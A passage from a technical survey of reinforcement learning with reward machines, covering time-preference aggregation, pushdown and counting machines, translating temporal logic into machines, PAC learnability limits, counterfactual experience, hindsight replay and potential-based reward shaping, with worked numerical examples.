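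### Objectives with different time preferences

A task can require memory even when every part of it has a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), from the University of Toronto, shows this for objectives that discount the future at different rates.

His example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

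| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But an agent without memory faces the same choice tomorrow and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no clever choice of fixed weights avoids the problem in general. He assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the four axioms and are dynamically consistent, which means that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences tomorrow. He also assumes that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values. With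 two objectives, dynamic consistency requires

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ,

where γ is the combined discount factor. If both weights are non-zero, both objectives must have the same discount factor, so there is no general method for objectives whose discount factors differ.

His solution is to let the weights depend on history, multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent now starts working.

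The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, but a finite reward machine cannot store these numbers exactly, because the ratio between them keeps changing. A two-state machine can still produce the best plan. It gives a reward of 0.5 for the first day of play, nothing for later play and 0.3 for each day of work, with a discount factor of 0.9. But under these rewards, playing twice and then working is worth 2.93, which is less than always working, whereas it is worth more under the original totals. A small machine may therefore give the right optimal policy and still rank other policies incorrectly.

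The impossibility result assumes that objectives may have different discount factors. Pitis notes that it does not hold if there is an objectively correct time preference. He also sees a drawback in his own solution, since a perfectly consistent agent follows its first day's preferences forever. He suggests letting the influence of past preferences fade gradually for agents that serve several generations of people.

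### What a finite machine can distinguish

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the expressive power of reward machines in terms of regular expressions. These are patterns built from symbols by putting them in sequence, offering alternatives and allowing repetition. In the coffee task, write c for a step with coffee, o for a step at the office, and x for a step with neither and no broken decoration. The histories that earn the reward are those that match

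(x or o)\* c (x or c)\* o

where the star means "any number of times, including none".

A reward machine needs only one state to express Markov rewards. With more states, it can also express a reward that depends on the past, provided the reward only distinguishes between histories that match different regular expressions in a finite set. It cannot express rewards that need finer distinctions, and Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting how many times the agent has reached a state.

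A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot keep track of arbitrarily large counts. In a task that Bester and colleagues proposed in 2024, the agent visits a cell marked A, and after each visit there is an even chance that the mark changes to B. Once the agent has seen B, it must visit C exactly as many times as it visited A. Suppose a designer tries to specify this task with a ten-state reward machine. The histories with 1, 2, …, 11 visits to A followed by B outnumber the states, so at least two of them, say those with 3 and 7 visits, leave the machine in the same state. From there it gives the same rewards for the same later steps, even though three visits to C should complete the task only after the history with 3 visits to A.

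Adding states to a reward machine raises the limit on how far it can count but does not remove it. If episodes have a maximum length, a large enough machine can count as far as it needs to, so the only obstacle is often the size of the machine required.

Reward machines cannot express every task either. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify an objective by the policy rankings that each can produce. Reward machines, LTL and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. The same is true of regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term for some property of the policy, such as its randomness, and of certain nonlinear functions of Markov rewards. The comparison covers only policies that depend on the environment state, but an agent with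 a reward machine normally uses the machine state too. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the formalisms general enough to cover all the others are too hard to optimise.

### Adding a stack

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* removes the limit on memory by adding a stack, a list in which the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top. Each transition and its reward depend on the machine state, the current label and the top symbol. A transition may replace the top symbol with any number of others. For the task with A, B and C, the machine can add a symbol for each visit to A and remove one for each visit to C. The counts match when no added symbols remain.

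The paper's main example is a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and go back the way it came. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the stack. If the agent goes right, right and up, the stack from top to bottom is up, right, right. On the way out, the machine checks that each move is the opposite of the top symbol and then removes that symbol, so the agent must go down, left and left.

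The stack extends reward machines from regular languages to deterministic context-free languages, which can also describe matching brackets and nested procedure calls. A single stack cannot check that the agent made equal numbers of visits to A, then B, then C, because matching the A visits against the B visits erases the record needed to check C. The counting reward automata of Bester and colleagues use numerical counters instead, and with two or more counters they can carry out any computation.

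The extra memory makes learning harder, because the agent's policy may now depend on everything in the stack. With four directions and at most ten moves recorded, there are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,101 possible stacks. The paper therefore also considers policies that depend only on the top k symbols of the stack. With k = 1 there are five possibilities, one for each direction and one for an empty stack, and in the maze the top symbol is all the agent needs to find its way back. In other tasks this restriction could reduce the reward the agent earns. The paper gives a condition under which it does not, but checking that condition requires solving the full problem with a bounded stack, which requires a model of the environment.

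In experiments on mazes with sides of 5, 10 and 20 cells, an agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in all three. An agent that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze, as did a counting reward automaton with ordinary Q-learning. The automaton's result was probably partly due to computing time, since it had to store the path as one large number and update it by repeated addition, and episodes stopped at a time limit. On the task with A, B and C, which suits counters better, the best counter-based agent did about as well as the agent that saw only the top symbol.

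Seeing only the top of the stack can also help an agent handle longer tasks than it trained on. In one experiment, agents trained on four deliveries per episode and then faced eight. Some agents learned separate skills for parts of the task and saw only the top one or two stack symbols when carrying out or choosing those skills. These agents eventually completed all eight deliveries consistently.

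## Translating temporal logic into reward machines

Some tasks, such as collecting ten items in any order, need a reward machine too large to draw by hand. A designer can instead write the task as a short formula in temporal logic and let software build the machine. But two formulas that look nearly alike can produce very different rewards, and some that look sensible never produce any reward.

### Linear temporal logic

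Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for checking computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of labels σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …. Formulas combine propositions with ¬, ∧ and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, define them as follows:

- "next φ" holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- "φ until ψ" holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

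Two abbreviations are used constantly. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means that ¬φ never happens. A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Some examples from the office gridworld:

| Formula | Task |
|---|---|
| eventually (coffee ∧ eventually office) | get coffee, then reach the office |
| eventually coffee ∧ eventually mail | get both, in either order |
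| always ¬decoration | never break a decoration |
| ¬office until coffee | get coffee, and stay out of the office before that |
| always eventually A | keep coming back to A forever |

"Eventually" includes the current step, so the first formula also holds if coffee and office are true at the same moment. A designer who wants office to be true strictly later than coffee has to write "coffee ∧ next eventually office".

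LTL formulas are interpreted over infinite sequences, but reinforcement learning episodes usually end. LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which De Giacomo and Vardi described in 2013, keeps the same syntax but interprets formulas over finite sequences. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses LTLf because episodes end. On the last step, "next φ" is false for any φ because there is no next step. A formula can therefore mean something quite different in LTLf. In LTL, "always eventually A" requires the agent to visit A infinitely often, but in LTLf it only requires the agent to be at A on the last step.

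A finite number of steps can sometimes determine whether an infinite sequence satisfies a formula. Any sequence that satisfies a co-safe formula, such as "eventually coffee", has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction. Any sequence that violates a safe formula, such as "always ¬decoration", has a finite prefix that guarantees the violation. The formula "always eventually A" is neither safe nor co-safe.

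### A common format

In 2018 the Toronto group had one learning algorithm for tasks in LTL and another for reward machines, and a third specification language would have needed a third algorithm. In 2019 Camacho and colleagues proposed translating every such language into reward machines, so that one learning algorithm could work for all of them. A designer could also combine rewards written in different languages.

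Their list includes LTLf, the safe and co-safe parts of LTL, regular expressions, and a past-looking version of LTL like the one Bacchus and colleagues used in 1996. It also includes parts of TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems, and of Golog, a language for programming agents. They suggest that restricted forms of English could work too.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can recognise the sequences that each of these languages describes. A DFA reads labels and changes state like a reward machine, but it has a set of accepting states instead of outputting rewards. LTLf can describe only some of the sets of sequences that DFAs can recognise. For example, a two-state DFA can check whether the agent has visited A an even number of times, but no LTLf formula can.

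Later work has extended the format. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses a version of LTLf whose formulas take values between 0 and 1, not just true or false. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) builds machines whose states include clock readings, so the number of states is no longer finite.

### From formula to automaton to machine

The designer writes a list of pairs (r : φ), each meaning "give reward r whenever the labels so far satisfy φ". The translation of Camacho and colleagues then has two steps:

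1. Software converts each formula into a DFA that accepts exactly the label sequences that satisfy it.
2. The reward machine runs all the DFAs side by side. Its state is the list of their current states. On each label every DFA moves, and the machine outputs the sum of the rewards for those that land in an accepting state.

Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives the same reward as the original list after every history. If the DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states, the machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states.

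One of their examples comes from a grid world modelled on Minecraft. To make a bridge, the agent has to collect wood and iron, in either order, and then use the factory:

eventually (got_wood ∧ eventually used_factory) ∧ eventually (got_iron ∧ eventually used_factory)

The first half needs a DFA with three states: no wood yet, wood but no factory since, and finished. The second half needs the same for iron, so running them together gives nine states. Some of the nine are redundant. Suppose the agent collects wood and uses the factory before it has any iron. It has finished the first half and still needs iron and then the factory. But an agent that has collected wood and not yet used the factory also needs exactly that, since the factory visit after the iron will complete both halves. Merging such states leaves five. If at most one event happens per step, the machine is:

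| Machine state | On got_wood | On got_iron | On used_factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, has neither | u₁ | u₂ | u₀ |
| u₁, has had wood | u₁ | u₃ | u₁ |
| u₂, has had iron | u₃ | u₂ | u₂ |
| u₃, has had both | u₃ | u₃ | t, reward 1 |

This table makes t a terminal state, which the 2019 definition did not have. Without one, the agent would earn the reward again on every later step, because any continuation of the sequence also satisfies the formula. With γ = 0.9, finishing the bridge would then be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 instead of 1, which matters if the designer has to balance it against other rewards. Camacho and colleagues avoided the problem in their coffee task by adding a clause to the LTLf formula that requires the agent, once it has coffee, to be at the office on the final step and at no earlier one. The formula is therefore true when the agent delivers the coffee and false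 on every later step.

In the worst case, the number of DFA states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A formula with n parts has up to 2ⁿ combinations of parts that may still need satisfying. A nondeterministic automaton, which can guess which combination applies, needs up to one state for each. A DFA has to track sets of combinations, so it can need up to 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is 256 for n = 3 and over four billion for n = 5. Camacho and colleagues report that existing tools such as Spot work well in practice. Even an easy formula can produce a large machine, though, as in the ten-item example. The designer no longer has to draw the machine, but a tabular learner still has to fill in values for each of its states.

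### "Always" and "until" in the coffee task

A natural formula for bringing coffee to the office without breaking anything is

eventually (coffee ∧ eventually office) ∧ always ¬decoration.

In the reward scheme of Vaezipoor and colleagues, the agent receives 1 as soon as the labels so far guarantee that the formula is true, −1 as soon as they guarantee that it is false, and 0 until then. The episode ends when the agent receives 1 or −1.

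At the start, the agent has the whole formula left to satisfy. After it gets coffee, "eventually office ∧ always ¬decoration" remains. After it reaches the office, only "always ¬decoration" remains. No finite number of further steps can guarantee that, since the agent could still break a decoration on the next one. So the agent earns 0 for a perfect delivery, the same as for never moving. The only other reward available is −1, so never moving is an optimal policy.

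The designer can fix this with "until":

¬decoration until (coffee ∧ (¬decoration until (office ∧ ¬decoration)))

After the agent gets coffee, the remaining formula is "¬decoration until (office ∧ ¬decoration)". Reaching the office makes this true, so the agent earns 1 and the episode ends. Breaking a decoration at any earlier point makes the formula false and earns −1. The resulting machine is the same as the hand-drawn one for the coffee task, except that the hand-drawn machine gave 0 for breaking a decoration.

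A third option is to keep the "always" formula, read it as LTLf, and use Camacho and colleagues' translation without its extra clause about the final step. The reward then depends on whether the labels so far would satisfy the formula if the episode ended at the current step.

| What the agent does | "Always", LTL | "Until", LTL | "Always", LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks a decoration before delivering | −1 | −1 | 0 |
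| Delivers and breaks nothing | 0 | 1, episode ends | 1 on delivery and on every later step |
| Delivers, then breaks a decoration | −1 | 1, episode ends before the breakage | 1 per step from delivery until the breakage |

The "until" formula describes a different task from the "always" formula, because it allows the robot to knock over a vase once it has delivered the coffee. This may not matter for a single delivery, but it would for a robot that stays in the building.

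Vaezipoor and colleagues explain LTL with a similar "always" formula, about coloured squares instead of coffee and decorations. For the avoidance tasks in their experiments, they generated formulas with nested "until" operators, which can be satisfied in finite time. An agent given the "always" formula in those experiments would never earn a positive reward, because that formula can't be satisfied in finite time.

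The opposite mistake is to write a formula that is too easy to satisfy. Camacho and colleagues translate "stay in the shed at night" as "always (is_night → at_shelter)". If night never falls during an episode, every policy satisfies this formula, whether or not it has learned to go to the shed. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proposes a way to measure such vacuous satisfaction for a whole policy.

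### Why infinite time is hard to learn

Alternatively, the agent can maximise the probability of satisfying the formula instead of a reward. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that for most formulas no algorithm can guarantee a good result after a finite amount of experience.

The guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples it needs may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps.

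A small example shows the main idea of the proof. An agent faces two buttons. Each press of the good button takes the agent to the goal with probability p, and each press of the bad one takes it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that keeps pressing the good button will reach the goal with probability 1, but it cannot tell which button is good until a press moves it.

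After N presses, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − p)ᴺ. The agent then has to guess, and whatever its method of guessing, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements of the buttons. So ½(1 − p)ᴺ must be no more than δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent does not know p, so no number of presses is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on this problem and found that the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

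The task here, "eventually goal", is co-safe. The "until" version of the coffee task is also co-safe, so it solves the reward problem but doesn't make the task PAC-learnable. A deadline would make it PAC-learnable, because "deliver the coffee within 1,000 steps" is finitary. Most experiments already impose such a deadline by limiting episode length.

Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but discounting changes the task. Alur, Bansal and colleagues prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that even for "eventually goal", no discounted reward machine has the right optimal policies in every environment. The proof applies to any history-dependent reward, so a more complex reward machine would not solve the problem.

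Their counterexample has a fast, risky route and a slow, certain one. Suppose the fast route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The slow route leads to a waiting room, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.01 on each step. The slow route is the better way to satisfy the formula, since it succeeds with probability 1. Now give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal:

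| Chance of leaving the waiting room, per step | γ | Value of fast route | Value of slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Raising γ to 0.999 fixes the problem in the first environment but not in the one with a slower exit. To choose γ correctly, the designer would need to know the transition probabilities. The discounted agent may not be the one making the mistake, though. Many people would prefer a 90% chance of coffee now to certain coffee at some unknown time, and the LTL objective does not reward speed.

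Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step removes this problem. A machine can output 1 on every step after the agent reaches the goal. The average is then 1 if the agent ever gets there and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success. Alur and colleagues show that average reward works for reaching a goal and for avoiding a danger. It fails for "always eventually A" if the machine reads only labels, because an agent can satisfy the formula while visiting A very rarely, and it may then earn a lower average than an agent that visits A often but sometimes fails. They left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could do better.

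*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for all of LTL. The machine records every transition the agent has experienced. It outputs 1 while the agent keeps to a loop that satisfies the formula, judging by the transitions recorded so far, and it updates this assessment when a new transition occurs. The result is useful in principle, but the machine is exponentially large, since a record of which of 100 possible transitions have occurred can take 2¹⁰⁰ values. The learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, …. From some round onwards all its policies are optimal, but the result of Yang and colleagues implies that the user cannot be told when that round has come.

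Recent work mostly adds an assumption or accepts a weaker guarantee. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) assumes a known lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. In the button example, an agent that knew p was at least 0.001 could calculate how many presses were enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for optimality in the limit by bounding the probability that a transition exists but has not yet appeared. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes guarantees for LTL as an open problem in continuous states and actions, which most robots have.

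### Machines built from plans

A correct formula can still give the agent little help. "Eventually has_bridge" translates into a two-state machine with no intermediate steps. The longer formula with wood, iron and the factory has intermediate steps, but it rules out any other way of making a bridge. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this world in which the agent can also make a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. If the grass is close and the iron is far away, the rope bridge is the better option, but an agent following the longer formula still has to fetch the iron.

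Illanes, Yan, Toro Icarte and McIlraith suggested in 2019 using a planner to supply the steps. The designer describes what each high-level action requires and what it changes. For example, using the factory requires wood and iron, uses them up, and produces a bridge. The planner then finds a plan for the goal, which software turns into a reward machine. A sequential plan fixes the whole order, such as wood, iron, factory, while a partial-order plan fixes only the ordering that matters, so the agent can get wood and iron in either order. Illanes and colleagues found that agents did better with machines from partial-order plans.

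A partial-order plan still commits the agent to one kind of bridge. Varricchione and colleagues instead compute all the partial-order plans for a goal and build one machine that allows any of them. The bridge has two such plans, which cover four sequences of actions. The machine has nine states: the start, three for the first item collected, four for the possible ordered pairs of items, and the end. The agent receives −1 per step until it has a bridge, so it earns the most reward by taking the shortest route.

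The larger machine allows everything a single-plan machine allows, so the best policy under it is at least as good. Varricchione and colleagues prove this. They also prove that the policy is optimal for the goal itself if the designer's description is "adequate", meaning that some plan includes the events an optimal policy would pass through. This condition matters because if the designer forgets that grass can make a bridge, the planner will never find the rope bridge and the machine won't include it.

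They tested the method on three tasks, each on ten maps of 41 by 41 cells, with 10 million training steps per agent. Agents with the maximally permissive machine ended up with higher rewards than the typical agent with a single-plan machine. This comparison pools good and bad single plans, so it does not show an advantage over the best one. On one map where the agent had to collect gold or a gem, the permissive agent took 60 steps, as many as an agent whose only plan was to get the gem. An agent restricted to getting gold by the rope bridge took 63, and one restricted to the iron bridge had still not learned to finish the task. With the permissive machine, the designer does not have to know in advance which plan suits the map.

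The permissive agents also learned more slowly, most noticeably on the gold-or-gem task, which had the most plans. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of high-level actions. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied sample of plans instead, which would make the machine smaller but weaken the guarantee.

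## Learning faster from counterfactual experience and shaped rewards

The agent has to learn what to do in every state of a reward machine, whether a person draws the machine or software builds it from a formula. The simplest method is ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, which updates a single entry q(s, u, a) after each step. It uses the machine only as a memory. Suppose the agent wanders into the office before it has any coffee. It learns only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. When it later picks up its first cup, it has to find the office again, because every table entry for "carrying coffee" is still at its starting value.

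### Counterfactual experience

The agent has more information than the baseline uses, since it knows the machine's rules. In their 2022 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues exploit this with counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step (s, a, s′), the agent goes through every machine state ū in U and computes what the machine would have done there with the same label. This gives a next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and a reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)). The agent then makes one update for each ū:

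q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α · [ r̄ + γ · max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ]

The target of each update is r̄ + γ · max q(s′, ū′, a′), or r̄ alone if s′ or ū′ is terminal. The baseline makes only one of these updates. The agent still chooses its actions according to the real machine state.

Take the step down from (4,5) to the office at (4,4), made without coffee. The label is {office}. If the whole table starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the step has these effects:

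| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | Entry for "down" at (4,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | stays at 0 |
| u₁, carrying coffee (counterfactual) | t | 1 | 1 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |

The next time the agent moves down from (4,6) to (4,5), still without coffee, the target for u₁ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and that entry rises to 0.225. After a few such walks, the agent has learned a route to the office without ever carrying coffee. The reuse also works in the other direction, so an agent that carries coffee past the second coffee station can improve its estimates for fetching coffee.

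Learning from counterfactual experience requires one update per machine state at every step, which would mean 1,024 updates for the machine that lets the agent collect ten items in any order. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) suggest making only a random subset of the updates when there are too many. The problem is worse for machines with clocks, because each combination of machine state and clock reading gives another counterfactual. *About Time* (2025), which extends the method to such machines, keeps only clock readings within a small distance of the real one, typically less than 5.

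### Why the method still converges

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Their two-line proof relies on Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning, which requires each update to use a next state drawn from the correct transition probabilities. In the product MDP, only the environment's move from s to s′ is random, and its probability p(s′ | s, a) is the same in every machine state. A step taken without coffee is therefore also a fair sample of the same step taken with coffee. The machine's rules then determine the next machine state and the reward.

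The term "counterfactual" slightly overstates what happens. The agent recalculates the reward and next machine state for a step that really took place, without predicting anything about a world it has not seen. This relies on the step being labelled correctly, and a wrong label now corrupts the entries for every machine state instead of only the current one.

It also assumes that the machine state does not affect how the environment changes. If a robot carrying coffee slipped more often than one with empty hands, and the environment state did not record the coffee, steps taken without coffee would be samples from the wrong distribution for learning about steps with it. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks of this kind. In one, a simulated patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has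 visited certain gene sites in the right order, and tend to improve after that. An automaton tracks the current phase, and a real step can update only the automaton states in that phase.

With that restriction, the extra updates are valid again, at least once the automaton is correct. They help more when they reach more states. In a traffic-light task, Corazza and colleagues found that each step updated an average of 5.6 automaton states over the first 100,000 steps, and the extra updates raised the average return over that period by 14.8 points on a scale that runs to 100. In the gene task, each step updated only 1.9 states, and the gain was 4.2 points.

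Convergence in the limit is a weak guarantee, since the baseline has it too. A stronger result would bound regret, the reward the agent loses along the way compared with an optimal policy. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) proves such bounds for a different type of algorithm, which estimates transition probabilities and plans with them. The main part of one bound is a sum of two terms, multiplied by a measure of how long it takes to get from one state of the product MDP to another. One term grows with the number of environment states and actions, and the other with the number of machine states and events. If an algorithm learned about each pair ⟨s, u⟩ separately, its bound would instead depend on the number of environment states times the number of machine states. As in CRM, the saving comes from applying what the agent learns about the building to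 every machine state.

### One Q-function or several

QRM, the 2018 predecessor of CRM, stores the same information differently. It keeps a separate Q-function q_u for each machine state and updates all of them after every step:

q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ]

Here r and u′ are the reward and next state that the machine would produce from u. The maximum uses the Q-function of u′ because the agent would consult it next. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove convergence by noting that each of these updates is a Q-learning update on the product MDP.

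QRM can also share experience between tasks. The 2018 paper gives an example with three tasks in the office environment: fetching coffee, patrolling A to D, and delivering both coffee and mail. Under the definition used then, the reward machines for these tasks had 4, 4 and 5 states, so QRM keeps 13 Q-functions. If the agent happens to reach the office location while patrolling, the experience doesn't help it learn to patrol, but it does help it learn both delivery tasks.

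CRM and QRM are the same algorithm when Q-values are stored in tables. Splitting CRM's table by machine state gives exactly QRM's Q-functions, with identical updates. The two differ when neural networks replace the tables, because QRM then needs one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as part of its input.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM and CRM in a simulated box of moving coloured balls. The two performed similarly, but CRM needed a much larger network. Each QRM network had six layers of 64 units, with roughly 20,000 weights between its hidden layers, while the CRM network had three layers of 1,024 units and about two million such weights. This difference is not surprising, because CRM's single network has to represent quite different behaviour for different machine states. The researchers left the trade-off for future work.

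CRM has a practical advantage over QRM because it requires almost no change to the learning algorithm. It adds the counterfactual steps to the store of past steps, and any off-policy method can train on them. QRM needs its own arrangement of networks, and Toro Icarte and colleagues did not see how to combine it with deep deterministic policy gradient, the method they used for continuous actions.

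### Hindsight experience replay

Relabelling old experience is also used outside reward machines. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that must reach a goal state and receives no useful signal until it does. After a failed episode, the program stores the steps a second time, replacing the goal with the state the agent actually reached, which makes the episode a success at a different task. The policy takes the goal as an input, so it can learn from both versions.

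Their motivating example is a row of n bits, of which the agent can flip one per step. The reward is −1 until the row matches a target. A deep Q-network learned the task only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it learned it with 50 bits. Ordinary exploration would not help there, because 50 bits have about 10¹⁵ settings. As with CRM, the justification is that the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not their effects.

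Hindsight replay relabels the goal state, while CRM relabels the machine state. CRM can therefore handle tasks that no single goal state describes, such as delivering coffee without breaking a decoration or patrolling in a loop. Hindsight replay can learn to reach goals unseen in training, but Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how to get the same generalisation to unseen reward machines.

CRM and hindsight replay also help with different obstacles. CRM makes rewards less rare only if some machine state would have given a reward for a step the agent actually took. If the agent never enters the office, every reward CRM generates is 0, but hindsight replay can still use the walk as a training example for reaching the place where it ended. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The combined method copies each episode once for every automaton state, then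 applies hindsight replay to each copy, using pairs of environment state and automaton state as goals. On the hardest of the paper's car-parking tasks, only the combination learned a successful policy.

### Shaping rewards from the machine

CRM leaves the rewards as they are. Another way to use the machine is to add intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. These extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In a well-known 1998 experiment, an agent that earned extra reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward forever.

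Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of shaping is safe. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same whatever Φ is. They also proved that an extra reward without this form may change which policies are optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

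The theorem leaves open where a useful Φ comes from. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute one from the reward machine, without a designer's help. They treat the machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can pick the label on each step, as if it could make "coffee" or "office" true at will. The value of a machine state then satisfies

v(u) = max over labels σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

with v = 0 for terminal states. Value iteration solves this by starting every value at 0 and applying the equation repeatedly until nothing changes. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the first pass gives v(u₁) = 1, because the label "office" pays 1 and ends the task. The second gives v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third changes nothing.

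The potential is minus the value, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1 and Φ(t) = Φ(b) = 0. The shaped rewards are:

| Event | Transition | Original reward | Added by shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting without coffee | u₀ → u₀ | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Getting coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | u₀ → b | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
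| Waiting with coffee | u₁ → u₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | u₁ → b | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1.0 |
| Delivering the coffee | u₁ → t | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.0 |

"Waiting" here means any step on which the machine state does not change, including steps towards the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that waiting gives a slightly higher reward with coffee than without, so the agent has a reason to fetch it. They also acknowledge that the table gives a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, the one thing the designer wanted to forbid. They cannot fix this by giving b a worse potential than t, because the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

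It does no harm to the optimum, because every policy gains the same amount. Over an episode, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(u′) − Φ(u₀)] + γ · [γΦ(u″) − Φ(u′)] + …

where u′, u″ and so on are the successive machine states. Each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Only −Φ(u₀) = 0.9 remains, plus a final term that is 0 at a terminal state and shrinks to 0 if the episode never ends. Starting from (4,6), four ways of behaving give these returns:

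| Behaviour | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever without coffee | 0 | 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.90 |
| Break a decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.90 |
| Get coffee, step back, break a decoration | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.90 |
| Deliver the coffee in four steps | 0.73 | 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 × 2 = 1.63 |

An agent that vandalises receives the 0.9 reward immediately, and one that idles receives it gradually, so their returns are equal. An agent that delivers still receives 0.73 more than either.

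The cancellation works only if the agent discounts at the rate used for shaping. Suppose a programmer kept these shaped rewards but raised the agent's discount factor to 0.99. Waiting forever without coffee would then be worth 0.09 / 0.01 = 9, and the four-step delivery only about 2.1, so the agent would do better to stand still and collect shaping rewards than to deliver the coffee.

### Why a half-trained agent may be misled

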